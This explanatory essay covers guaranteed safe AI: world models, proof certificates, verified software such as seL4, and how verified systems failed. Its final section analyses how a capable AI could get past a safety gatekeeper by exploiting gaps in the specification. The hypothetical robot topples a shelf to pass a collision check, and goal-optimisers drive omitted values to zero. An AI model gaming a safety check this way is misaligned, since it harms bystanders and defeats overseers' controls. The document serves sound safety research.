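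An unnecessary entry in the last column only makes the verifier refuse some plans, but a missing entry can make a proof worthless. If an engineer left out the possibility of someone bumping into the stationary robot because it hadn't happened in a hundred observed trips, the verifier could "prove" that nobody ever touches the robot. The speed limit for people is just as important, because a child who covers three metres in one step can go from "clear" to "touching", which the model excludes. The designers no longer have to foresee every situation. They still have to foresee how fast people can move, but that is a much shorter task, and a runtime monitor can check the answer.

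The model allows each person to take any step of up to a metre, without assigning probabilities to the steps or explaining why people move. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The proof has to cover every possible step. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for modelling people because they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They add that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

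Nondeterminism works well for collisions, because physics limits how people can move, but badly for conversation. If the readers of a chatbot's answer might react in any way at all, almost any answer could lead to an injury, and the verifier would reject it. The designers could exclude the strangest reactions, but choosing which ones takes the kind of knowledge about people that nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

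### Doubts about the detour

The robot's quieter route had a collision risk of 0.00005 per step, or about 0.15 per cent over 30 steps, which the gatekeeper accepted. The decision can change with the way the designers express their doubts about that figure. (The numbers are again invented.)

| What the designers can say | Chance of a collision over 30 steps | Within the 0.2 per cent limit? |
|---|---|---|
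| The risk per step is 0.00005 | about 0.15% | Yes |
| It is 0.00002 or 0.0001, each with probability one half | about 0.18% | Yes |
| It is at most 0.0001 | up to about 0.30% | No |
| It is 0.00005, but at each step the model may be wrong with a chance of 0.0001 | at most about 0.45% | Not guaranteed |

In the second row, the designers have probabilities for the two possible models, so the verifier can average over the models. In the third, they have only a range for those probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), so the verifier must use the worst case, and the gatekeeper refuses a route whose true risk may well be acceptable.

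The last row adds the 0.15 per cent chance of a collision within the model to the roughly 0.30 per cent chance, from the earlier bound, that the model fails at some step. The true risk is probably lower than this sum, since a wrong model does not always lead to a collision. But a verifier that works only within the model would still report 0.15 per cent, and the gatekeeper would accept the plan on that figure unless someone had set it to add the chance that the model fails.

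To keep the total below 0.2 per cent, the chance of a model error would have to be under about one in 60,000 per step. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital would need to observe about 180,000 steps, or 6,000 trips, without an error. Even then, the estimate would hold only if the steps were independent and future steps resembled them. The proof cannot establish this error rate, so the hospital would have to rely on the kind of testing that proofs were meant to improve on.

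### Models learned from samples

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that building an abstraction normally requires precise knowledge of how the system behaves. Several recent methods relax this requirement by learning the abstraction from data. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, worked on two of them.

Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, describe a tool that needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two starting points can end up after one step under the same random disturbance. The tool works roughly as follows:

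1. It divides the possible states into cells. For a pendulum, each cell covers a small range of angles and speeds.
2. It runs the simulator many times from each cell under each action, and records where the system ends up.
3. It uses the Lipschitz constant to enlarge each recorded endpoint into a region that contains every endpoint the same disturbance could have produced from anywhere in the starting cell.
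4. It counts the regions that lie entirely inside a given target cell, and those that at least touch it. These counts, with a statistical margin for the limited number of samples, give a lower and an upper limit on the probability of reaching that cell.
5. It looks for the best policy against an imaginary adversary who always chooses the least favourable probabilities within those limits.

The result is a policy and a lower bound on the probability that the policy satisfies the specification. The user chooses the bound's confidence level. Leaving the modelled region counts as failure, so the bound does not depend on what happens outside that region.

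This method allows for events that are missing from the data, so the engineer who watched a hundred uneventful trips would still have to include the bump. If none of 1,000 samples ends in a collision, the upper limit on the probability, at 95 per cent confidence, is still about 0.3 per cent. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that enlarging the regions can also add transitions that nobody observed.

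In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) reduce the data and memory such models need. They assume that separate random disturbances affect each coordinate, such as a robot's position or speed, and estimate the probabilities for one coordinate at a time. On benchmarks that included a swinging pendulum and a four-dimensional robot model, their method guaranteed a probability of success up to 25 percentage points higher than an earlier method did, and used up to 23 times less memory.

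The method gives these guarantees without using the system's equations, but they depend on conditions that the samples cannot establish. The Lipschitz constant has to come from elsewhere, and the guarantee covers only the system that produced the samples. If that system was a simulator, someone still has to show that it matches the hospital. *DARSY* can in principle use data from a real system instead. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes the dependence on such conditions explicit for systems that rely on cameras, using a nested guarantee. The system is probably safe if the abstraction is sound, and the abstraction is sound only with a stated confidence.

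The size of the model is a further obstacle. With four coordinates divided into 20 cells each, an ordinary model of this type has room for about 51 billion numbers per action. The version by Nazeri and colleagues reduces this to about 26 million. But the positions of thirty people in a ward take up sixty coordinates, which gives 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, combinations of cells. Even the smaller version needs entries for every combination. The three-state model avoided this problem because a person had noticed that only the nearest human matters.

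### A wall missing from the sample

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that language models could write world models as programs, which people could read and audit. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, tested a simple form of this idea. A language model wrote a program to predict a small simulated system, and the program passed if it reproduced a sample of random runs. A planner then used the accepted program to choose actions.

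In one of the simulations, a cart can reach a small reward on its left, while a larger reward on its right lies behind a wall. If a random run hits the wall with probability r, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. In the setting where hits were rarest, r was 0.0024, so 100 runs would all miss the wall about 79 per cent of the time.

Whenever the sample did not contain the wall, the language model wrote a program without one, the program passed the test, and the planner drove the cart into the wall and kept it there. When the sample contained the wall, or the similar barrier in a pendulum simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote exactly the right rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a two-dimensional patch, the models tested wrote no correct rule in 156 attempts.

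The simulations are toys and the paper is one researcher's preprint, but the formula for the probability of missing a rare event is exact and applies to any test on random samples. The planner made matters worse because the reward led it to the part of the world that the random runs had seldom reached. Where the acceptance test gave a firm guarantee, it covered only about 2 per cent of the planner's queries. An earlier companion paper, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), includes a hand-built game in which part of the world model passed 8,156 checks without a mismatch, but the player that relied on it lost every game. The paper recommends judging a model on the situations the planner considers, or by the results of play.

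The sampling tools would not simply have solved the cart's problem, because no finite Lipschitz constant bounds how the cart's speed changes when it hits a wall. The wall stops the cart abruptly, so two carts that start almost in the same place can end the step at very different speeds. Contact with the wall is also what a collision specification is meant to prevent.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that an agent keep a measure of how reliable its model is in each part of the world. In his example, a warehouse robot learns in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut that looks safe because it has never met the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified until the robot has more data. The robot would then correctly refuse the route instead of being surprised by a forklift, but the paper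 is a research agenda, and Delgrange has not yet shown that the approach works.

### A DNA synthesiser as a test case

More ambitious world models face the objection that biology and society have no complete sets of rules from which to calculate. Even with complete rules, a prediction needs initial conditions, and nobody can measure a human body, let alone a population, in enough detail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues more generally that people who have a world model and a specification have not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

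His main example is DNA synthesis. As he understands Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a synthesiser would have to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because researchers do not know what all human DNA does and the proof would also require quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, count synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early targets, which they think need no complex world model.

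The two sides are discussing different specifications. Engineers could prove that a program rejects every sequence that is on a list of known pathogens or differs from one of them by only a few letters. The proof would not require modelling any biology, because the program only compares strings of text. But this specification is a written list, and it has the first weakness in full because a new pathogen is not on it.

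A small model can greatly extend the list. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and most of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins have several three-letter codes, about three on average. Roughly 10⁴⁷ different DNA sequences can therefore encode a protein of 100 amino acids. A specification that forbids the protein, and uses the table of 64 codes to translate each sequence, covers all of them. The proponents' claim is true in this case, since the rule covers sequences that its author never saw.

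But a different protein with the same harmful effect would pass. To exclude it, the specification would have to refer to effects on the body, and nobody has a model of those effects reliable enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious proposal, an AI that decides which sequences a laboratory may make, has this problem. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is therefore right about the broad specification but does not apply to the narrow one.

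Designers could fall back on a conservative rule that allows only sequences people have already used safely. The rule would be easy to verify, but it would block most research on anything new, and the evidence that the permitted sequences are harmless would come from experience rather than proof.

### How good the replies are

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, reply that physics is more complete than the objection implies. They think that the best current theories are entirely accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, and that a specification could require a system to stay within those conditions. But they expect that producing and verifying models on this basis would take immense computation, and they concede that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. That depends on facts about human cells, which people would have to infer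 from data and treat as uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research aim and describes them as still challenging to construct.

A defender can add that proofs do not always need detailed simulation. Conservation of energy is enough to prove that a frictionless pendulum never swings above its starting height, however long it runs. Engineers can also choose designs that have such simple properties, so they never have to prove anything about arbitrary machines. This reply is strong for locks, chips and brakes, but weak for the human body, because it was not designed to make proofs easy.

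The paper also gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. The detour shows that this works when the designers know what they are uncertain about and can put a limit on it. When they can't, they have to guess the limit or set it so high that the gatekeeper rejects almost everything.

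The second reply is that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such models are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that people could read one. The AI's model might exist only as billions of numbers in a neural network, which would put it at level 1, and people would have no good reason to trust the AI's own account of it. The AI also needs to know less than the verifier does, just as a poisoner needs only one substance that kills while a safety inspector has to know about every substance that might. An AI can also cause harm through a plan that goes wrong, which doesn't require an accurate model.

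The third reply, that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, is correct. But Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. That is true of proofs but too strong for safety in general, because some methods assume less than others. A clinical trial can give good evidence that a drug is safe without a model of the cell, on the assumption that future patients will resemble those in the trial. That assumption can fail, but the trial assumes far less than a theory of human biology would.

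How well a world model addresses the first weakness therefore depends on the kind of harm. It largely addresses it for collisions, because a few assumptions about speed and distance cover situations that no list could. For DNA, it does so only as far as the protein it encodes. For speech, markets and politics, designers can currently keep the guarantee only by excluding most of what people might do or by refusing most of what the AI proposes.

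Even an excellent world model helps only with new routes to outcomes named in the specification. A model that included bacteria could predict that the robot would carry an infection into the ward, but the gatekeeper would still let the robot through until someone wrote into the specification that infections count as harm.

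## What a proof covers and where verified systems have failed

The verifier has to cover every case that the world model allows, and no hospital could test them all. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give. Several levels in the ranking use fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a system large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that break it.

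| Level | What the verifier does | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | Nothing |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | A rough impression |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | A result that others can audit and compare |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | The same, for more varied cases |
| 4 | Fuzzes the system, using its responses to design the next inputs | Faults that fixed tests would miss |
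| 5 | Also looks at the system's internal states | Faults in rarely used parts |
| 6 | Samples inputs so that it would eventually cover all of them | Full coverage, after infinite time |
| 7 | Does the same, but starts where trouble seems likeliest | Full coverage after infinite time, with faults probably appearing sooner |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has covered so far | How much remains unchecked at any moment |
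| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero | A limit that holds throughout the world model |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read | The same limit, which people can check for themselves |

Dalrymple and colleagues require level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. If a level 7 verifier runs for a month without finding a fault, nobody knows whether it has covered most of the dangerous inputs or almost none. The level 8 requirement is stricter than their Definition 3.1, which also accepts an assurance that an estimate will eventually converge on the right answer. The stricter requirement is better, because an assurance of eventual convergence places no limit on the error after a month.

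They do not consider level 10 necessary for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the short checker and not the proof itself.

### A certificate for a robot near the stairs

Suppose a robot is returning to its charging dock along a row of tiles. The dock is on tile 0, and a staircase begins at tile 10. At each step the robot moves one tile towards the dock with probability 2/3 and slips one tile the other way with probability 1/3. The trip ends at the dock or at the stairs. The robot is now on tile 3, and the hospital wants a limit on the chance that it ever reaches the stairs, however long the trip takes. (The figures are invented.)

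An AI proposes the function V(x) = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰, where x is the number of the tile, and claims that the chance is at most V(3), which is 1/128 or about 0.78 per cent. The checker has to confirm three facts:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at the stairs. This is true because V(10) = 1.
- From any tile between the dock and the stairs, the expected value of V after one step is no higher than V is now. A slip doubles V and a step towards the dock halves it, so the expected value is 1/3 × 2V(x) + 2/3 × ½V(x) = V(x).

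Mathematicians call a quantity like V, whose expected value never rises, a supermartingale. The expected value of V starts at no more than 1/128, so it is still at most 1/128 at any later time. Let h be the probability that the robot has reached the stairs by then. V is at least 1 in those cases and never negative in the others, so its expected value is at least h. Therefore h is at most 1/128.

The exact probability is 7/1023, or about 0.68 per cent, so the certificate slightly overstates the risk, which is safe. The check used only simple arithmetic about single steps and did not depend on how the AI found V, but the result covers trips of any length. When the model has no randomness, engineers use a similar certificate called a barrier function. Its value is at most zero wherever the system can start and above zero wherever the system would be unsafe, and no step can raise it from zero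 or below to above zero.

Suppose the floor is wet and the robot slips with probability 0.4. If the world model includes this, the expected value of V after a step is 1.1 times its current value, and the checker rejects the certificate. The AI could offer 1.5ˣ⁻¹⁰ instead, which passes but gives a limit of about 5.9 per cent. If nobody has updated the model to include the wet floor, the checker still accepts the first certificate. The proof is valid, but the robot on the wet floor has more than five times the risk that the hospital thinks it has accepted.

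### Programs that nobody can decide

Some critics argue that formal verification is impossible in principle, citing Rice's theorem. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For example, no program can always tell whether another program will ever erase the disk. Suppose a program D could. For any program p that has no access to the disk, someone could write a new program that runs p and erases the disk if p finishes. Running D on the new program would show whether p ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

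A gatekeeper doesn't need D. It can refuse every program that arrives without a valid proof, and checking a proof always takes a finite time. It will also refuse some harmless programs, and no improvement to the theory in which the proofs are written can avoid this completely. If every harmless program had a proof, one could run any program while searching for a proof that it never erases the disk. Either the program would erase the disk or the search would succeed, so this method would decide every case, which is impossible.

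This is a minor problem for most engineering, because programmers can choose designs they know how to prove safe. The amount of work a proof takes is a much larger obstacle.

### What it took to verify a small kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein and his colleagues (2009) described it at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed executable version, and 8,700 lines of C code. They proved that the C code "refines" the abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do.

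Their model lets programs running on the kernel do anything, just as the three-state model of the hospital let visitors take any step of up to a metre. The proof therefore covers malicious programs as fully as well-behaved ones, and nobody had to predict what an attacker would try. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or enter an infinite loop, whatever requests those programs make.

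Writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and general research and 11 into seL4 itself, and it came to 200,000 lines. In the first of the proof's two stages, about 80 per cent of the effort went into finding and proving more than 150 invariants, which are properties of the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve.

Several student projects that used the kernel and an early port to another processor revealed 16 defects. Verifying the C code then revealed another 144. The first stage of the verification effort also led to about 500 changes in the two higher-level descriptions, roughly half of them to fix bugs in the algorithms or the design.

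Klein and his colleagues acknowledge the cynical view that such a proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the abstract specification is about a third as long as the code when written in the same notation, and much easier to reason about. Researchers later proved properties of the specification itself. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports proofs that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that the machine code matches the C program, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The proofs now run to well over a million lines.

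### Attacks on a verified drone

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, put this kind of software into vehicles. Before the work began, professional attackers took over the programme's quadcopter in flight. They made it stop accepting its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves.

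In the first phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that produces only memory-safe code. They proved, among other properties, that the software drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The attackers then had six weeks, the source code and all the design documents, but could not break in remotely. The new software had about 80,000 lines, roughly ten times as many as seL4, but the proofs established only a few security properties, not that everything the software did was correct.

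In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide a computer on the quadcopter into two compartments. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other held unverified software, Linux and a camera program. They also did this on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. This time the attackers started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. In a test flight they destroyed the camera program, but they could not escape the compartment or disrupt the flight.

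This is perhaps the closest existing test of the conditions a gatekeeper would face, because a hostile program had complete control of its own part of the computer. The attackers' failure to break in for six weeks is only test evidence, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider weak on its own. But it complements a proof well, since the attackers could look for false assumptions behind the proof. In 2021 the organisers of a challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference, invited participants to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

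The programme did not cover physical access to the vehicles or faults in their hardware, and it could not prevent jamming. The researchers proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter, but an attacker could stop messages from arriving.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

A guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right but isn't proved. It includes the specification, the assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and the checker. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined the trusted bases of three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when messages are lost or a server crashes.

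A study of three verified research prototypes found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for such bugs over more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the absence of them here is good evidence that the proofs worked. However, the study covers only three prototypes, and its method may have missed faults in other parts of the trusted base, such as the operating system.

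The shim bugs came from false assumptions. Verdi's shim assumed that a server would receive each client request in one piece, so a partial delivery could crash the server. It also erased the old copy of its data before saving a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another crash occurred in code generated from a verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function listing the missing entries ran out of memory. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

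IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. The program did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, it still passed verification. The specification of sorting that accepted an empty list had the same kind of gap. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had promised, so whether this was a bug depends on what users expected. The second specification error was plainer. A test in Chapar was supposed to check that a photograph had arrived with a post, but it checked the post instead, so it always succeeded.

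The most serious tool errors were two faults in IronFleet's verification framework that could make it report an incorrect program as verified. The third only prevented verification, which is inconvenient but safe. These errors were in software around the prover rather than in its core, so they were checker errors only in the broad sense. A small checker reduces this risk only if the programs that pass it the proof and report its answer are equally reliable.

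Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for the places where verified code meets unverified code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers also propose deliberately breaking a correct program to see whether verification fails, a check that would have exposed the missing requirement in IronFleet. A hospital could similarly test its gatekeeper with a plan known to be dangerous.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

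Also in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced an attack on the handshake that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key. About twelve years earlier, other researchers had published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret from outsiders and confirms each device's identity to the other.

The attack is consistent with both results. The attacker intercepts and resends the third of the handshake's four messages, which makes the device install the same key again. Installing a key resets a counter that should give every packet a different number. The device then reuses numbers with the same key, which can let the attacker decrypt packets without learning the key.

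This was mainly an error in the specification, which had no clause requiring a device to install each key only once. One could also blame the model, since it did not represent key installation at all. The two errors are hard to separate here because a specification cannot forbid an event that the model cannot represent.

### Hardware that behaves differently from its model

CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, shows how much a proof depends on its assumptions. Fisher and colleagues report that researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part nobody had yet verified and in the model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no bugs in its verified middle part, although they found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler they tested.

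Hardware can also break the basic assumption that a memory location keeps its value until a program writes to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The program can then change data it has no permission to write. Heiser lists this among the dangers that seL4's proofs do not cover. The proofs would still be valid after such an attack, because they assume the processor and memory behave as designed.

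The proofs also do not cover information leaks through timing. One program may learn something about another's secrets by measuring how long its own memory operations take. Researchers are trying to prove that seL4 can prevent this, but Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that their argument relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. If the proof succeeds, the protection will still depend on processor designers keeping that contract.

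The most instructive recent failures are in seL4 itself. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault on older 32-bit Arm processors that let a program with the right permissions crash the kernel by requesting maintenance of the cache, a small fast memory, for a page of memory no longer in use. The fault affected every earlier version of the kernel, including verified ones, because the proofs assume that cache operations behave properly. Klein and his colleagues had noted this gap in 2009 and relied on ordinary testing to cover it. A second fault in verified versions let one program overwrite the contents of another program's hardware register, and the proof had again assumed that the responsible code was correct.

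Both faults are errors in assumptions, and neither contradicts a theorem. The same release repaired a worse fault that let an attacker run any code inside the kernel, but only in unverified versions for Intel-type processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had likewise reported a crash that affected only unverified versions. The foundation then audited the code in verified versions that the proofs do not cover. The foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the AI company Anthropic pointed out a number of the problems fixed in the next release.

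seL4's assumption about the cache concerned only a few operations of a documented machine, yet the error lasted through every version up to 2026. A guaranteed safe AI system for a hospital would also need assumptions about how people walk, how patients react and what the cameras miss. Its trusted base would be much larger and would change more often, so seL4's record is encouraging about proofs but less so about the assumptions and trusted components they depend on.

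### Machines that write proofs

Heiser estimates that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years, so at that rate a specification ten times as long would take about 1,100. Dividing the system into independent modules would reduce the effort, but a microkernel's parts depend on one another too closely to divide easily. Specialists are also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

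More automatic methods existed before language models, but they proved less. Facebook's analyser Infer could process millions of lines of code a day but checked for only two kinds of error. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will produce strong proofs at a similar scale. They suggest training a system that works only with mathematics, computer science and a theorem prover, so that it learns little about people or the wider world and has few opportunities to cause harm.

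*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a prover that combines a language model with older tools. The language model proposes each step of a proof, and the proof assistant Isabelle accepts or rejects it. Other tools try to repair rejected steps, rank the partial proofs, and prove the easier goals when the search gets stuck. The prover proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, far more than earlier language-model provers or Isabelle's own automatic tools.

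That is impressive for theorems about real systems software, and an error by the language model cannot produce a false theorem as long as Isabelle's checker is sound. But it doesn't show that a machine could have done three quarters of the work on seL4, because people had already stated the theorems, including the invariants that took most of the effort in the first stage, and divided the argument into pieces small enough to prove.

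The unproved quarter matters too, because a proof with a gap guarantees very little. Isabelle's users write "sorry" in place of a proof they have not yet found, and seL4's developers date its verification from 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry". If a result needs 20 theorems and a prover has an independent 77.6 per cent chance of proving each, it will prove all 20 only about 0.6 per cent of the time. People can fill the gaps or restate a difficult theorem, so such a prover is already useful to an expert. It is less useful to a gatekeeper that needs a complete proof before a robot can move.

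The largest verified systems are still about the size of the seL4 kernel, and extending them remains slow. In 2026, after years of work, the company Proofcraft completed a correctness proof for a version of seL4 that shares processor time between critical and less critical tasks, but the proof covers only one type of processor. The standard proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

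AI that writes new code together with its proof has an easier task than AI that must prove existing code correct, because it can choose a program that is simple to verify. Fisher and colleagues draw the same lesson from human projects. Small components are the most promising place to start. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 in which most components have fewer than 500 lines of code. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify these components one at a time, because seL4 keeps them from interfering with one another.

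Translating old programs into safer languages is another good candidate, which Dalrymple and colleagues give as an example. The new program must do what the old one did, so much of the specification already exists. In the study by Yang and colleagues, AI provers had a low success rate with expert-written specifications, which suggests that they are less dependable when the specification is new.

### Why large neural networks are harder

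The programs in these studies are made of instructions that people can read and divide into parts, while a large neural network consists of numbers adjusted by training. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input of a given length, so a verifier could in principle check every case, and Rice's theorem is not an obstacle.

Neural networks are hard to verify because the number of cases can double with each unit. A common type of unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A verifier that considers both possibilities for each unit may have to check up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations for 100 units, and large networks have millions of units.

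Verifiers can save computation by calculating only the range of values that each unit might produce. This is sound but loses information. If two units both carry the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only the two ranges must allow for anything from −1 to 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become so wide that the verifier cannot prove anything useful, even about a safe network. More precise methods also track some of the relationships between units, which takes more computation.

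Proving that a language model never gives harmful advice requires a specification that defines harm, and unlimited computing power would not supply that definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two ways around these difficulties. One, from Seshia, is to prove the whole system safe by dividing the requirement among its parts, using tools that automatically work out what each part may assume about the others. A car's braking system might then be provably safe as long as its neural network detects obstacles often enough, an assumption that testing would have to support. The other, from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to replace the network with an ordinary program that does the same job, which AI could write directly or extract from the trained network. This would help most where a short program exists, and nobody knows whether one exists for most of what a large language model does.

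Dalrymple's alternative design, in which the gatekeeper checks each action separately, avoids having to prove anything about the network.

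## Whether a capable AI would find what the specification leaves out

A gatekeeper that checks each proposal does not limit how the AI arrives at it. This could bring back the third of Bostrom's weaknesses, that a literal and capable agent follows the letter of a rule against its intent. The argument runs as follows:

1. The gatekeeper admits any plan that meets the specification in the world model.
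2. Some of these plans cause harm that the specification does not cover.
3. The AI chooses among the admissible plans according to its own aims.
4. If a harmful plan serves those aims best, a sufficiently capable AI will find it and propose it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital robot's task rewards fast deliveries. The gatekeeper rejects the busy corridor because the chance of hitting someone there is about 0.5 per cent, above the limit of 0.2 per cent. A tall shelf of supplies stands at the corridor's entrance. If the robot enters and topples the shelf behind it, hardly anyone can walk in, the chance of a collision falls to 0.1 per cent, and the gatekeeper approves the plan. The shelf may crush a patient or block a bed on its way to surgery, but the specification counts only collisions between the robot and a person. Without the limit, the robot would have driven down the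 corridor and left the shelf alone, so the safety rule itself created the incentive to topple it.

Harmful plans may be very rare. If one admissible plan in a million is harmful, an AI that picks 1,000 plans at random has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a harmful one, but an AI that searches ten million plans would find ten harmful ones on average.

But an AI that finds a harmful plan may not choose it. If harm had nothing to do with how well a plan served the AI's aims, the best of the ten million plans would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The best plan would almost certainly be harmful if harmful plans always served those aims better than harmless ones. The argument therefore requires a reason to expect that harm helps the AI achieve its aims, as it does in the shelf example.

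*Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains an early version of this argument. One participant imagines an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible but has a rule against making more than 10,000 a day. It could still obey the rule by making giant paperclips that later break up into millions of small ones.

Another participant replies that making the constraint part of what the AI wants would not be enough. An AI that sincerely cared about not murdering anyone could still encase everybody in "carbonite", alive but unable to interfere, because its rule covered only murder. This reply is convincing, and it means that an AI can exploit a gap in a specification without being hostile to it.

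### Goals that leave something out

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger in terms of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, the number of falls on a ward may be a good guide to how well the staff look after patients, but an AI that had to minimise falls could keep every patient in bed.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a robot that maximises a goal containing only some of the features of the world that people value. Limited resources force trade-offs between all the valued features. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the robot could still lower it to increase one in its goal, so the state would not be final.

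One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, and assuming that no feature can fall below zero, the system might go through these stages:

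| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better, because revenue and quality had been neglected. It then continues past the best point and leaves people worse off than at the start, while its score rises throughout.

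Their main theorem says that the loss can be as large as one likes, whichever features the goal includes, under these conditions:

- The robot keeps pushing its score towards the highest attainable value, and nobody changes the goal.
- For any level of total value, the attainable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
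- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

The second condition is plausible when each further gain in a feature adds less value relative to the resources it takes. The third is harder to judge because some losses have a natural limit, such as when a ward is already empty.

In this model the AI maximises a goal, which its task supplies, while a safety specification acts more like a floor under the features it covers. The theorem then suggests that the hospital robot may sacrifice anything that neither its task nor the specification covers, such as the shelf and whoever stands beside it. It also suggests that the robot may push a protected feature down to its floor. If risk saves time, the robot has a reason to use the whole 0.2 per cent.

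Including every feature in the goal does not solve the problem either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider goals that include everything people value but weigh it differently than people do. For example, an AI running a restaurant, whose goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that pursuing such a goal can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst efficient state, where a state is efficient if no feature can improve without another getting worse.

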